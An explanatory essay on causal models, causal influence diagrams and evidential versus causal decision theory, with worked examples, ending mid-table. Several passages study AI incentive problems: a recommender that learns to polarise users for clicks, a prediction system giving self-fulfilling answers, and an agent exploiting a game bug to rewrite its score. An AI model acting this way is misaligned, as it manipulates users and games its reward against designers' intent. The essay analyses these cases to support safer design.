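# Causal influence diagrams and the line between an agent's decision procedure and its world model

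## Causal graphs, interventions and expected utility

A causal influence diagram shows an agent and its situation. It is a causal graph, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, that also marks which variable the agent chooses and which one measures how well things turn out. Formal decision theories, which are rules for choosing under uncertainty, start from much the same material: a model of the world, a choice and a list of options.

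Causal influence diagrams build on two older bodies of work, causal modeling and expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the mathematics of causal models to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the biologist Sewall Wright. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later gave it much of its present form. Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

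### Variables and graphs

A random variable is a quantity with a range of possible values and a probability for each. Three examples are whether the air pressure is low or normal, whether a barometer reads low or normal, and whether a storm follows. Falling pressure causes both the falling barometer reading and the storm, so storms regularly follow a falling barometer even though the barometer does not cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* uses this case as a counterexample to the view that a cause is simply whatever an effect regularly follows.

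The probabilities in this example are invented. Pressure is low with probability 0.3. The dial reads low with probability 0.9 if pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise. A storm follows with probability 0.8 if pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise.

A directed graph is a set of variables with arrows between some of them. It is acyclic if no route along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself, and a directed acyclic graph is usually called a DAG. If an arrow runs from X to Y, then X is a parent of Y. The descendants of X are the variables you can reach from X by following arrows forward. The barometer's graph has two arrows, from pressure to the dial and from pressure to the storm. Pressure is the only parent of the dial and of the storm, and neither is a descendant of the other.

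The graph earns its keep through the joint distribution, which is the full list of probabilities for every combination of values. Three two-valued variables have eight combinations. A distribution factorises over a graph when it equals a product with one term per variable, each term conditional on that variable's parents (pa):

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

For the barometer, this comes to P(pressure) × P(dial | pressure) × P(storm | pressure). The chance of low pressure, a low dial and a storm together is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216. Five numbers determine all eight entries, and the reduction grows quickly as graphs get larger.

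The product form assumes that the dial and the storm are independent given the pressure, meaning that the dial carries no further information about the storm once the pressure is known. That would fail if the graph left out another common cause, such as humidity, which might make the dial stick and also feed storms. Both the arrows in a DAG and the missing ones therefore represent assumptions.

### Observing the dial and setting it

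Suppose someone sees that the barometer reads low. Either pressure is low and the dial is right (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27), or pressure is normal and the dial is wrong (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07). So the dial reads low 34% of the time, and pressure is low in 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, of those cases. The chance of a storm is then 0.79 × 0.8 + 0.21 × 0.1, or about 0.66, up from 0.31 before anyone looked at the dial.

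Now suppose the same person pushes the needle to "low" with a finger. The needle's position no longer depends on the weather, and the chance of a storm stays at 0.31.

Ordinary probability has notation only for the first case. The conditional probability P(storm | dial = low) restricts attention to the occasions on which the dial happens to read low. Pearl writes the second case as P(storm | do(dial = low)), where the do operator stands for an intervention that sets a variable from outside. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) distinguishes conditioning, which changes our perception of the world, from intervening, which changes the world itself.

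Computing the effect of an intervention takes a causal graph, meaning a DAG whose arrows stand for direct causal influence. "Direct" is relative to the variables in the graph. If someone added the barometer's spring as a fourth variable, the arrow from pressure would run to the spring, and a second arrow would run from the spring to the dial. Given such a graph, do(X = x) amounts to a piece of surgery. Delete every arrow into X, fix X at x, and leave everything else as it was. In the formula, this means striking out X's own term from the product:

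P(pressure, storm | do(dial = low)) = P(pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

Summing over the two values of pressure gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Only descendants of the dial could have changed, and the dial has none.

The direction of the arrows matters a great deal, but the probabilities alone do not determine it. The same eight probabilities also factorise over a graph in which the dial drives the pressure and the pressure drives the storm. Someone who believed that graph would predict that pushing the needle lowers the air pressure and makes the chance of a storm 0.66. Without a further assumption, such as an order in time, observing barometers cannot distinguish the two graphs, but pushing the needle a few times would.

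The surgery also assumes that the intervention affects other variables only through the one it sets. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the example of a drug. A patient who takes it because a researcher assigned it may respond differently from one who has to take it against a religious objection. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) makes the related point that a causal model must specify how to measure and intervene on each variable. Both are obvious for a barometer but much less so for something like an agent's policy.

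### Structural causal models and three levels of question

A causal graph with probabilities is enough to predict what an intervention will do on average. It is not enough to work out what would have happened on one particular Tuesday. For that one needs a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its parents and some noise. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a package of four things:

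- background variables U, which factors outside the model determine;
- the variables of interest V;
- one function for each of these, vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ);
- a probability distribution over U.

All the randomness comes from the noise terms. In the barometer example, the dial might match the pressure unless a noise term flips it, which happens 10% of the time. The storm might depend on the pressure and a random number between 0 and 1, occurring if the number is below 0.8 when pressure is low, or below 0.1 when pressure is normal. Once the noise terms are fixed, the functions determine every other value. An intervention replaces one function with a constant and leaves the others unchanged.

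A model of this kind can answer three sorts of question, which Pearl arranges as a hierarchy: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining).

| Level | Question about the barometer | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The dial reads normal. Will there be a storm? | 0.13 |
| Intervention | Someone forces the dial to normal. Will there be a storm? | 0.31 |
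| Counterfactual | The dial read low and a storm came. Would it have come if someone had held the dial at normal? | 1 |

We compute the counterfactual in three steps. We first use what actually happened to update the probabilities of the noise, then replace the function for the dial with the constant "normal", and finally recompute the other variables with the updated noise. The dial is not an input to the storm's function, so the storm still comes. Papineau (1978) reports the same intuition without the formalism, saying that, given the drop in pressure, the rain would have followed even if the barometer had not fallen.

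In the barometer case the levels differ only in degree, but Bareinboim and colleagues construct a medical example in which they give opposite answers. A quarter of a population has a natural resistance to a disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant and 30% of the others survive. Only resistant people show a certain symptom, and doctors mostly give the drug to people with that symptom. In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive against 32% of untreated ones, so the drug looks effective, but only because it goes mostly to the people it helps. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The counterfactual question again has its own answer, which is that about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug.

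The same paper proves that for almost all structural models, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all", complete data at one level leave some questions at a higher level unanswered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models illustrates the gap between the upper two levels. Suppose that asbestos exposure causes lung cancer, and that 11% of exposed people and 6% of unexposed people get it. Ted was exposed and fell ill. The probability that he would have stayed well without the exposure could be anything from 0.45 to 1, depending on whether asbestos also protects some people who would otherwise have become ill, which the two rates do not reveal.

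Somebody deciding what to do next can usually manage without the top level. "What if I do this?" is a question about an intervention.

### Expected utility

Predictions alone do not choose anything. A chooser also needs some measure of how good each outcome would be. Utility is a number for this: the utility of an outcome, in the definition that Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives, measures how far it is preferred, or preferable, to the alternatives. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to it:

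EU(a) = Σ P(outcome o, if action a) × U(o)

The agent can then use the model to find the probability of each outcome under each action, average the utilities weighted by those probabilities, and choose the action with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. It also lists four difficulties for the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, probabilities too vague for a single number, and aversion to risk. A small decision problem with precise probabilities avoids the first three, but not necessarily the fourth.

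Even in a small problem, though, misreading the word "if" can lead to the wrong answer. The encyclopedia's entry on causal models describes Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days and cannot tell which. The deficiency raises her chance of eating a banana from 0.1 to 0.9, and her chance of a migraine by the same amount. Bananas have no effect on migraines. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. The graph has the same shape as the barometer's, with potassium in place of pressure, the banana in place of the dial and the migraine in place of the storm.

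If Cheryl predicts by conditioning, as in evidential decision theory, the chance of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and 0.12 given that she does not. The expected utilities are about −12 and −2.4, so she does not eat it. If she predicts by intervening, as in causal decision theory, the chance of a migraine is 0.26 either way. The expected utilities are then −4.2 with the banana and −5.2 without it, so she eats it. Many philosophers think the first answer is plainly wrong, since the banana is harmless. The entry is more cautious, noting that if Cheryl regards her own eating as an intervention from the outset, her model of the situation already has no arrow from potassium to the banana, and the two calculations agree.

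### What the recipe takes as given

Cheryl needed a causal graph with its arrows in the right direction, along with the probabilities, before she could start her calculations, and the method she used does not include a step for producing this model.

The recipe also has no step that produces the list of actions. Cheryl compares eating a banana with not eating one. Suppose a supplement could reliably cure the deficiency for the day. Taking it with the banana would cut the chance of a migraine to 0.1 and raise her expected utility to −1, which is higher than either of her options. Her model already contains the information needed to calculate this, but the recipe doesn't evaluate the supplement because it isn't on the list.

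Finally, something has to mark which variable Cheryl is choosing, because the do operator can be applied to any variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* says that an intervention "has no essential connection with human action". In an example from the textbook chapter *Intervention*, studying leads to passing a test, which leads to a prize. One can set the prize directly, "as if by the power of God", or set the test result, or set the studying. The model allows all three, but the student can do only the last. Cheryl's model likewise permits do(migraine = no), which is better than any breakfast she could have. Her arrows and probabilities would be the same if she could choose whether to have a migraine but not whether to eat a banana.

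## What a causal influence diagram specifies

An influence diagram puts into the graph the mark that Cheryl's model lacked, the one that shows which variable she is choosing.

### From decision analysis to causal arrows

Analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to estimate the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. The standard tool was the decision tree, which needs a separate branch for every sequence of choices and events. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, the region had too many possible scenarios for a tree. An influence diagram has one node per variable, so it grows much more slowly as variables are added. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), which first appeared in the early 1980s, presents the diagram as a formal description that computers can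 process and people without technical training can read.

Earlier influence diagrams were mostly meant to help people make decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) instead used them to predict what an AI system will do if it is good at maximising some objective. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) developed the approach further. Both papers required the arrows to have a stricter meaning than they had in the earlier diagrams.

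In older influence diagrams, an arrow between two uncertain variables could mean merely that one helps predict the other. In the 1990s, David Heckerman and Ross Shachter proposed a weak causal condition, under which everything a decision affects must be its descendant in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues require every arrow to be causal.

The difference is easy to miss because it may not show up in the probabilities. Suppose a switch turns on a heater, and the heater warms a room. One diagram has arrows from the switch to the heater and from the heater to the room. A second has arrows from the switch to both the heater and the room, but none between them. Both diagrams give the same probabilities however anyone uses the switch, and both meet the weaker condition. But only the first diagram predicts that unplugging the heater leaves the room cold. Everitt and colleagues use a pair of diagrams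 with this shape to show that a diagram that meets only the weaker condition can fail to show an agent's reason for controlling something.

The same thing can happen upstream of a decision. The weaker condition places no constraint there, so it would allow an arrow from a weather forecast to the weather. Anyone who read that arrow as causal would conclude that a change in the weather cannot affect what someone following the forecast does.

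Heckerman and Shachter required less because they thought the meaning of an intervention was sometimes unclear, as with intervening on someone's sex. They preferred to add an explicit decision node for each intervention under discussion. A fully causal diagram doesn't need these added nodes, since one can ask about controlling any node directly, but its author has to know what setting each node would involve.

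### The diagram, the model and the missing function

A causal influence diagram (CID), as *Agent Incentives* defines it, is a directed acyclic graph whose nodes fall into three sets:

- structure nodes, also called chance nodes, which describe the agent's surroundings;
- decision nodes, whose values the agent chooses;
- utility nodes, which have numerical values and no arrows leading out of them.

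An arrow into a decision node is an information link. The parents of a decision are everything the agent observes before making it, so a variable without such a link is hidden from the agent at that point. If there are several utility nodes, the agent maximises the expected value of their sum. Without the labels, a CID is just a causal graph. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) illustrates this with a worked comparison.

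Some of the labelling can be automatic. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that adds one utility node for each variable with a value contribution of its own, and draws arrows into that node from the variable and its direct effects. Somebody still has to supply the graph of chance and decision variables that the algorithm starts from.

A CID has no numbers in it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, added them with the structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"). It is a package ⟨G, ℰ, F, P⟩:

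- G is a CID in which every variable has finitely many possible values;
- ℰ contains one noise variable for each node, including the decisions;
- F contains one function for each node except the decisions, which computes the node's value from its parents and its noise;
- P is a probability distribution over the noise variables, which are independent of one another.

F has no function for the decision, so a policy supplies one. For a single decision D, a policy π is a function from the observations and D's noise to an action. The noise lets the policy randomise. Adding π to F gives an ordinary structural causal model, ⟨ℰ, V, F ∪ {π}, P⟩, where V is the set of all the variables in the diagram. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses this setup, in which a CID and a policy together determine the probabilities of all the variables.

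The model contains no probability for any action, or for anything downstream of the decision, until someone supplies a policy. This is useful to a modeller who wants to change the agent's circumstances. For example, the modeller can add an information link without revising any existing function, because the decision has no function yet, and then compare the best policy with the link to the best policy without it.

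In a CID of Cheryl's breakfast, an arrow from potassium to the banana would mean that she observes her potassium level before eating. She can't, so the arrow must be removed. Conditioning on her eating the banana then gives the same result as intervening on it, as it did when she treated her own eating as an intervention. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that CIDs effectively assume causal decision theory, because no information flows backwards from a decision to its causes.

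A footnote in the same paper connects these diagrams to two stances described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A causal graph can represent the physical stance, where we predict what a thing will do from how its parts work. An influence diagram can represent the intentional stance, where we treat the thing as an agent with a goal and predict that it will do whatever best achieves that goal.

Both stances can apply to the same machine. The trained weights of a recommendation system define a function from user data to posts, and a causal graph can include that function like any other. If users' tastes change, the causal graph predicts that the system will keep applying the old function, while the influence diagram predicts that it will adopt a new best policy. Which prediction is correct depends on whether the system keeps learning, and researchers have based an experimental test for identifying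 agents on this difference.

### Choosing posts for a user

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the SCIM with a system that chooses which posts to show a social media user. The decision D is whether to show a political or an apolitical post. The post can affect the user's opinion O, and both the post and the opinion affect the utility U, which is whether the user clicks. The arrows therefore run from D to O, from D to U and from O to U.

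The following numbers are made up. A political post polarises the user with probability 0.6, and an apolitical one with probability 0.2. A polarised user clicks with probability 0.9, and an unpolarised one with probability 0.5. Apolitical posts are a little more appealing in themselves, which adds 0.1 to either click probability.

To write the opinion as a function with noise, we can give O a ten-sided die. After a political post the user becomes polarised on a roll of 6 or less, and after an apolitical post on a roll of 2 or less. A second die does the same job for clicks. The statistician Philip Dawid objected to deterministic functions of this kind because they force a modeller to make up details. Here, using one die for both sorts of post implies that a political post would also polarise anyone whom an apolitical post polarises. That might be false, and it could affect a counterfactual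 about a particular user, but it makes no difference to the expected number of clicks:

EU(political) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

EU(apolitical) = 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

The system observes nothing in this version, so its policy can only be to show the same post every time or to choose between the two by lottery. A lottery that shows the political post with probability p gets 0.68 + 0.06p clicks on average, so the best policy is to show the political post every time.

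This result is slightly odd, given that apolitical posts are more appealing. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through a particular variable, and the other has all the remaining effects. Here, one copy shapes the user's opinion and the other is the post that the user can click on.

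| Post on offer | Opinion shaped by a political post | Opinion shaped by an apolitical post |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Apolitical | 0.84 | 0.68 |

The system can get only 0.74 with the political post or 0.68 with the apolitical one, because the same post affects the result both directly and through the user's opinion. With opinion held fixed, the apolitical post always does better by 0.10, but the political post's effect on opinion is worth 0.16. So the system shows political posts only because they polarise people, even though nobody gave it polarisation as an objective.

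### Reading incentives off the graph

We needed numbers to work out which post the system would show, but Everitt and colleagues prove that some facts about incentives depend only on the arrows. The table below gives four of their results for diagrams with one decision.

| Incentive on X | What it asks | Condition on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent do better by observing X before it chooses? | X is not downstream of the decision, and is d-connected to a utility node that is, given the decision and the other observations |
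| Response incentive | Would every optimal policy react to some change in X? | A directed path runs from X to the decision, after deleting useless information links |
| Value of control | Could the agent do better if it could also decide how X behaves? | A directed path runs from X to a utility node, after deleting the same links |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision affect utility by way of X? | A directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node |

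The condition for value of information depends on d-connection, which tests whether information can flow between two variables given what we already know. Information can flow along or against the arrows. If a route passes through a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), observing the middle variable blocks it. For example, a barometer reading adds no information about the weather once we know the air pressure.

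A collider, where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), blocks a route until we observe B or one of its descendants. For example, a burglary and an earthquake can each set off an alarm. The two are independent, but if we know the alarm has rung, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Two variables are d-connected if at least one route between them is open.

To try out the rest of the table, we need to give the post-choosing system something to observe. Suppose that half of all users behave as described above, and that the other half have settled opinions that no post can polarise. Settled users click on political posts with probability 0.5 and on apolitical ones with probability 0.6. A system that can't distinguish the two groups should show everyone apolitical posts, which average 0.64 clicks per user, against 0.62 for political ones. If it could observe each user's group,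 it would show political posts only to the persuadable users and average 0.67. Observing the group therefore adds 0.03 clicks per user.

In practice the system might have a profile that identifies the user's group correctly 90% of the time. The diagram now has an arrow from group to profile, an information link from profile to decision, and an arrow from group to opinion. The best policy is to follow the profile, which gets 0.662. The profile has value of information, and so does the group itself, since seeing it directly would raise the figure to 0.67. A printout of the profile would have no value of information, because the profile blocks every route from the printout to the clicks. Everitt and colleagues call a link from such an observation nonrequisite, and the table lists these links for deletion.

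Both the profile and the group have a response incentive. If a user's group changed, the profile would usually change too, and then so would the post. Response incentives can be good, for instance when we want a system to react to its off switch, but they can also be a sign of unfairness.

Everitt and colleagues discuss a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their hypothetical diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. Race has no value of information, because adding it would not improve a prediction that already uses the school. But race does have a response incentive, because every optimal prediction depends on the school, and the student might have attended a different school if their race had been different. They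 prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute would change some decisions.

Hiding the high school from the predictor removes the response incentive on race. It also gives race value of information, because observing race would now help predict the grade. The redesigned predictor is fair in this sense only if nothing else it observes is a proxy for race.

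Many variables have value of control even though the agent can't affect them. The post-choosing system would get 0.74 if it could make every user persuadable, but posts have no effect on which group a user belongs to. Carey and colleagues note that, by this measure, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign at once. For this reason they introduced a narrower measure, which the 2021 paper calls an instrumental control incentive. It covers only variables on a path from the decision to the utility. In our example these are the user's opinion and, trivially, the clicks.

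This last criterion has a short proof. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, then either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so the decision cannot influence the utility through X. If there is such a path, we can build a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are zero. The utility then equals the decision, so the agent should choose 1. If X instead took the value it has when the decision is 0, the utility would fall from 1 to 0. Hence at least one model on that graph has the incentive.

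### Using the graph to redesign a system

A designer who wants to eliminate an instrumental control incentive can look for an arrow to remove. Posts affect opinions whatever the designer does, but the arrow from opinion to utility depends on the objective. To remove that arrow, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Before being polarised, the user clicks on political posts with probability 0.5 and on apolitical posts with probability 0.6, so the system now shows apolitical ones.

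This works only if the prediction is about the original user. If the designer trains the click model on records of people who had already been reading the system's posts, the model could predict 0.74 and 0.68. The system would then choose politics again, even though the new diagram has no path through opinion. Carey and colleagues warn about such cases, where one variable acts as a proxy for another, and suggest training the click model on users who have each seen only one post. In this example, even that would not be enough if a single post can polarise someone before they decide whether to click, so the designer would also need to measure clicks before the opinion can shift.

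Some redesigns remove different arrows at different times. Everitt and colleagues consider a question-answering system that predicts stock prices. If people trade on its answers, it can earn its reward by giving a self-fulfilling answer. As a remedy, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed tossing a biased coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on whether it was correct. There is no arrow from the world to the reward on heads, and none from the answer to the world on tails, so there is never a complete path from the answer through the world to the reward.

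*MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards over a sequence of actions. In ordinary training, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on every state and reward that follows each action. MONA instead trains the agent only on the immediate reward and an overseer's approval of the action, which limits the incentive to the current step.

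An agent may change a variable even if it has no incentive to control it. Posts chosen for predicted clicks, for example, still change what people think. Instrumental control incentives don't cover such side effects, so an optimal policy could shift opinions a long way in one direction without gaining anything from the shift.

### What the arrows leave open

When a condition in the table fails, no model on that graph has the incentive. When it holds, at least one model has the incentive, though perhaps not the one we care about. For example, if polarised users clicked no more often than others, the graph for the post-choosing system could still have its arrow from opinion to clicks, but the system would gain nothing by changing opinions.

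Everitt and colleagues list this overestimation among the limits of their method. They suggest that it may be rare, since mathematicians have shown that almost all probability distributions make d-connected variables dependent, and the result could probably be extended to incentives. This seems too optimistic for value of information. In the example with two groups, showing a user politics is the better choice only if the user is persuadable with probability above 0.625. A profile with 55% accuracy never raises the probability that high, so the system still shows everyone apolitical posts. The profile therefore has no value, because information is valuable only if it can change the decision. The same would be true with slightly different numbers. When there are only two actions, a weak signal often can't change which one is better.

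The criteria also don't measure how strong an incentive is. In the original example, the graph shows that opinion is a possible means to more clicks, but not that its effect outweighs the greater appeal of apolitical posts. The criteria assume an optimal agent as well. Everitt and colleagues admit that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defend the assumption as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. I think this defence is weaker for small incentives, because a fairly good system could easily miss a gain of 0.008 clicks per user.

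Incentives are also harder to identify when a diagram has several decisions or agents. Everitt and colleagues give the example of actor-critic training, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's objective is a good score, and the diagram has no path from its action through the state of the world to that score. But the critic learns to predict real rewards, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world. The single-decision criterion misses this because it assumes the critic is fixed. For one agent making several decisions, Everitt and colleagues report a complete criterion for value of information, provided the agent remembers enough of what it knew earlier. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) addresses cases that don't meet this condition.

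### The designer's diagram and the agent's own model

In the 1970s, the person making a decision could use an influence diagram to choose. When Everitt and colleagues draw a CID of a recommendation system, the system has no access to it. The diagram is the designer's account of the system and its surroundings, and Carey and colleagues point out that the analysis doesn't depend on the agent's architecture. The agent may have its own world model, which can be very different from the designer's diagram.

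The system's own model can be much simpler than the designer's diagram. A system could try political and apolitical posts on a few thousand users, record click rates of about 0.74 and 0.68, and show political posts from then on. Those two numbers would be its entire model of the world, with no variable for opinions. The designer's diagram would still correctly show that the choice depends on opinions. If posts stopped affecting opinions, and 20% of users were polarised regardless, the same trial would produce click rates of 0.58 and 0.68, and the system would settle on apolitical posts. A system can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on opinion without having a concept of opinion or a plan to change one.

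An agent's model can also be detailed and wrong. Suppose a system does represent opinions but underestimates the effect of political posts, giving them a 0.3 chance of polarising someone when the true figure is 0.6. It would expect 0.62 clicks from political posts and 0.68 from the alternative, so it would choose the alternative. A designer using the correct numbers would predict that it chooses political posts. Everitt and colleagues accept in their 2019 paper that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on reality, and they mention an extension, networks of influence diagrams, that has separate nodes for what agents believe.

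Sometimes the designer misses a causal path. The same paper cites a demonstration that a player can make *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code by pressing the right sequence of buttons. Someone drawing a diagram of the game would probably include arrows from the buttons to Mario's movements and from those movements to the score, but would be unlikely to include one from the buttons to the program that calculates the score. An agent that came across this trick while playing could learn to use it, and the designer's diagram would not show that possibility.

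## A decision theory as a function of its inputs

A formal decision theory is a function that takes the agent's own model, however wrong, and some other inputs, and returns an action. Two of these functions appeared in the example of Cheryl's breakfast. Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on an action, while causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on it, and the two need different inputs.

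### The two equations

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from a version of the expected utility formula that leaves the meaning of "if" open:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

Here a is an action, x is everything the agent has observed so far, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The hooked arrow stands for "if", so P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario where the agent observes x and then does a. The philosopher James Joyce proved a theorem that covers any theory of this form, however the arrow is interpreted. In his view, EDT and CDT value outcomes in the same way and differ only in the probabilities they use to weight them.

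EDT reads the arrow as ordinary conditioning:

EDT(P, x) = argmax over a in 𝒜 of E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

- P is a probability distribution over the variables in the agent's model, including her own action.
- OBS is the variable for what she observes, and x is its actual value.
- ACT is the variable for her action, and a is one of its possible values.
- 𝒜 is the action set, which has to be finite.
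- V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value given whatever follows the bar.
- "Argmax" means "the a that makes this largest".

CDT takes one more input, a causal graph G, and replaces conditioning on the action with an intervention:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in 𝒜 of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

CDT still conditions on the observations and treats only the action differently.

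The right-hand side of the equation for CDT(P, G, x) also uses ACT, 𝒜 and V, so these are inputs too, although the brackets omit them. They correspond to the decision node, its possible values and the utility node in a causal influence diagram. In Cheryl's supplement example, a larger action set would have changed the answer while P and G stayed the same.

A causal graph is only one way to supply the causal information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes versions by the philosophers Brian Skyrms and David Lewis that have no graph. Lewis's agent instead assigns probabilities to "dependency hypotheses", each of which is a full account of how the things she cares about depend on what she does:

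EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a)

Every probability in this formula is an ordinary one, because the causal content is inside each hypothesis K. The agent still has to divide the possibilities correctly. Lewis pointed out that if each K groups together all the worlds that are equally good, every action gets the same expected utility.

### Building a hypothetical

To follow either equation, an agent needs a world model, which Yudkowsky and Soares call M. M could be a collection of beliefs and hunches, a full probability distribution, or an approximation stored in a neural network. For each action a, the agent modifies a copy of M to represent what the world would look like if she did a. This copy, written M with a superscript a ↪, is her hypothetical for a. She calculates a value for each action from its hypothetical and takes the action with the highest value.

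In EDT, M is P updated on the observations, and the agent builds each hypothetical by also conditioning on the action. In CDT, M is the pair (P, G), and the agent builds each hypothetical by intervening on the action. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares favour, the agent intervenes on the output of its decision function.

An agent can construct a hypothetical without believing it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which someone makes for a calculation and then throws away. For example, someone who is almost sure she will decline an offer can still construct a hypothetical in which she accepts it. Changing a variable in the model also doesn't change the thing that the variable represents.

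This lets Yudkowsky and Soares separate failures of an agent's world model from failures of her decision procedure. They note that an agent given a model of checkers would lose at chess, but we would learn little from her defeat about how well she makes decisions. They therefore compare decision theories only on problems where the agent's model is accurate.

They also offer three readings of an equation such as EDT's:

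- It can be a constraint on the agent's probabilities. Under EDT, for example, Cheryl's probability of a migraine "if she eats a banana" has to equal her conditional probability, 0.65.
- It can be advice about what information to gather and how to construct hypotheticals from it.
- It can be an algorithm that a person could follow or a programmer could build into a machine: take P and x, compute the expected value of each action, and carry out the best one.

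The difference between the constraint and the algorithm matters when we ask whether a real system "has" a decision theory. A system that acts from habit could satisfy the constraint without calculating anything. The algorithm requires P in a form that the system can store and compute with, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the full calculation would be intractable for realistic models. They study the ideal versions because they expect approximations to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

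### Palm surgery

Soares works through the algorithmic reading of CDT in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, a post on the blog Minding Our Way. He imagines a fortune teller who can reliably read people's destinies from their palms. Most people who get a good fortune end up happy. He asks whether you should have surgery on your palm to ensure a good fortune.

His model has four nodes:

- Surgery? is a program that implements the agent and outputs yes or no.
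- Destiny is good or bad, with equal probability.
- Fortune is good if the agent has surgery, and otherwise matches Destiny.
- The payoff is $100 if Destiny is good and $10 if it is bad, minus $10 for any surgery.

The CDT procedure then goes as follows:

1. Mark the action node, which is Surgery?.
2. List the available actions, yes and no.
3. Mark the payoff node.
4. For each action, replace the program in the action node with a constant function that always returns that action, and calculate the expected payoff.
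5. Return the action with the highest expected payoff.

| Action | Destiny good | Destiny bad | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | $90 | $0 | $45 |
| No surgery | $100 | $10 | $55 |

So the agent turns down the surgery. Because step 4 replaces the program in the action node with a constant, she also doesn't have to predict the program's output before choosing. That prediction would be circular, since the program is the one carrying out these steps.

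The first three steps involve no calculation and simply supply ACT, 𝒜 and V.

Soares uses the example to introduce causal reasoning, but EDT also gets it right. The nodes Surgery? and Destiny have no parents and are independent, so learning that someone had surgery doesn't change the probabilities of their destiny. Conditioning therefore gives the same $45 and $55.

It is a mistake to treat the fortune as the thing being chosen. Soares describes someone who wants surgery because nine out of ten people with good fortunes do well in life. In Soares's model, that ratio holds if one person in nine has the operation. People with good fortunes then average $89 and people with bad fortunes $10, so paying $10 for a good fortune seems worthwhile. But most people with good fortunes have them because they have good destinies, and surgery changes only the fortune.

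The bad advice comes from marking the wrong node, Fortune, as the action node and then conditioning on it. If someone marked Fortune but intervened on it instead, the expected payoff would be about $54 for either fortune, because nothing is downstream of Fortune.

### Whether probabilities are enough

EDT's shorter list of inputs would be an advantage if P contained everything a chooser needs. Most of the debate over whether it does has concerned Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice, but that problem may be a poor test. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT recommends "managing the news", or choosing an action because it would be a good sign. But they deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, because some rival theories reach the same verdict as EDT.

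Critics of EDT have also used an ordinary medical example with no predictor. Doctors tend to give HAART, a combination drug treatment for HIV, to patients who are already very sick, so treated patients may die more often than untreated ones even if the drugs save lives.

In this invented version, half of all patients are very sick, and doctors treat 80% of the very sick and 20% of the others.

| Death rate | Treated | Untreated |
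|---|---|---|
| Very sick patients | 50% | 60% |
| Other patients | 5% | 10% |
| All patients in the records | 41% | 20% |
| If doctors treated everyone, or no one | 27.5% | 35% |

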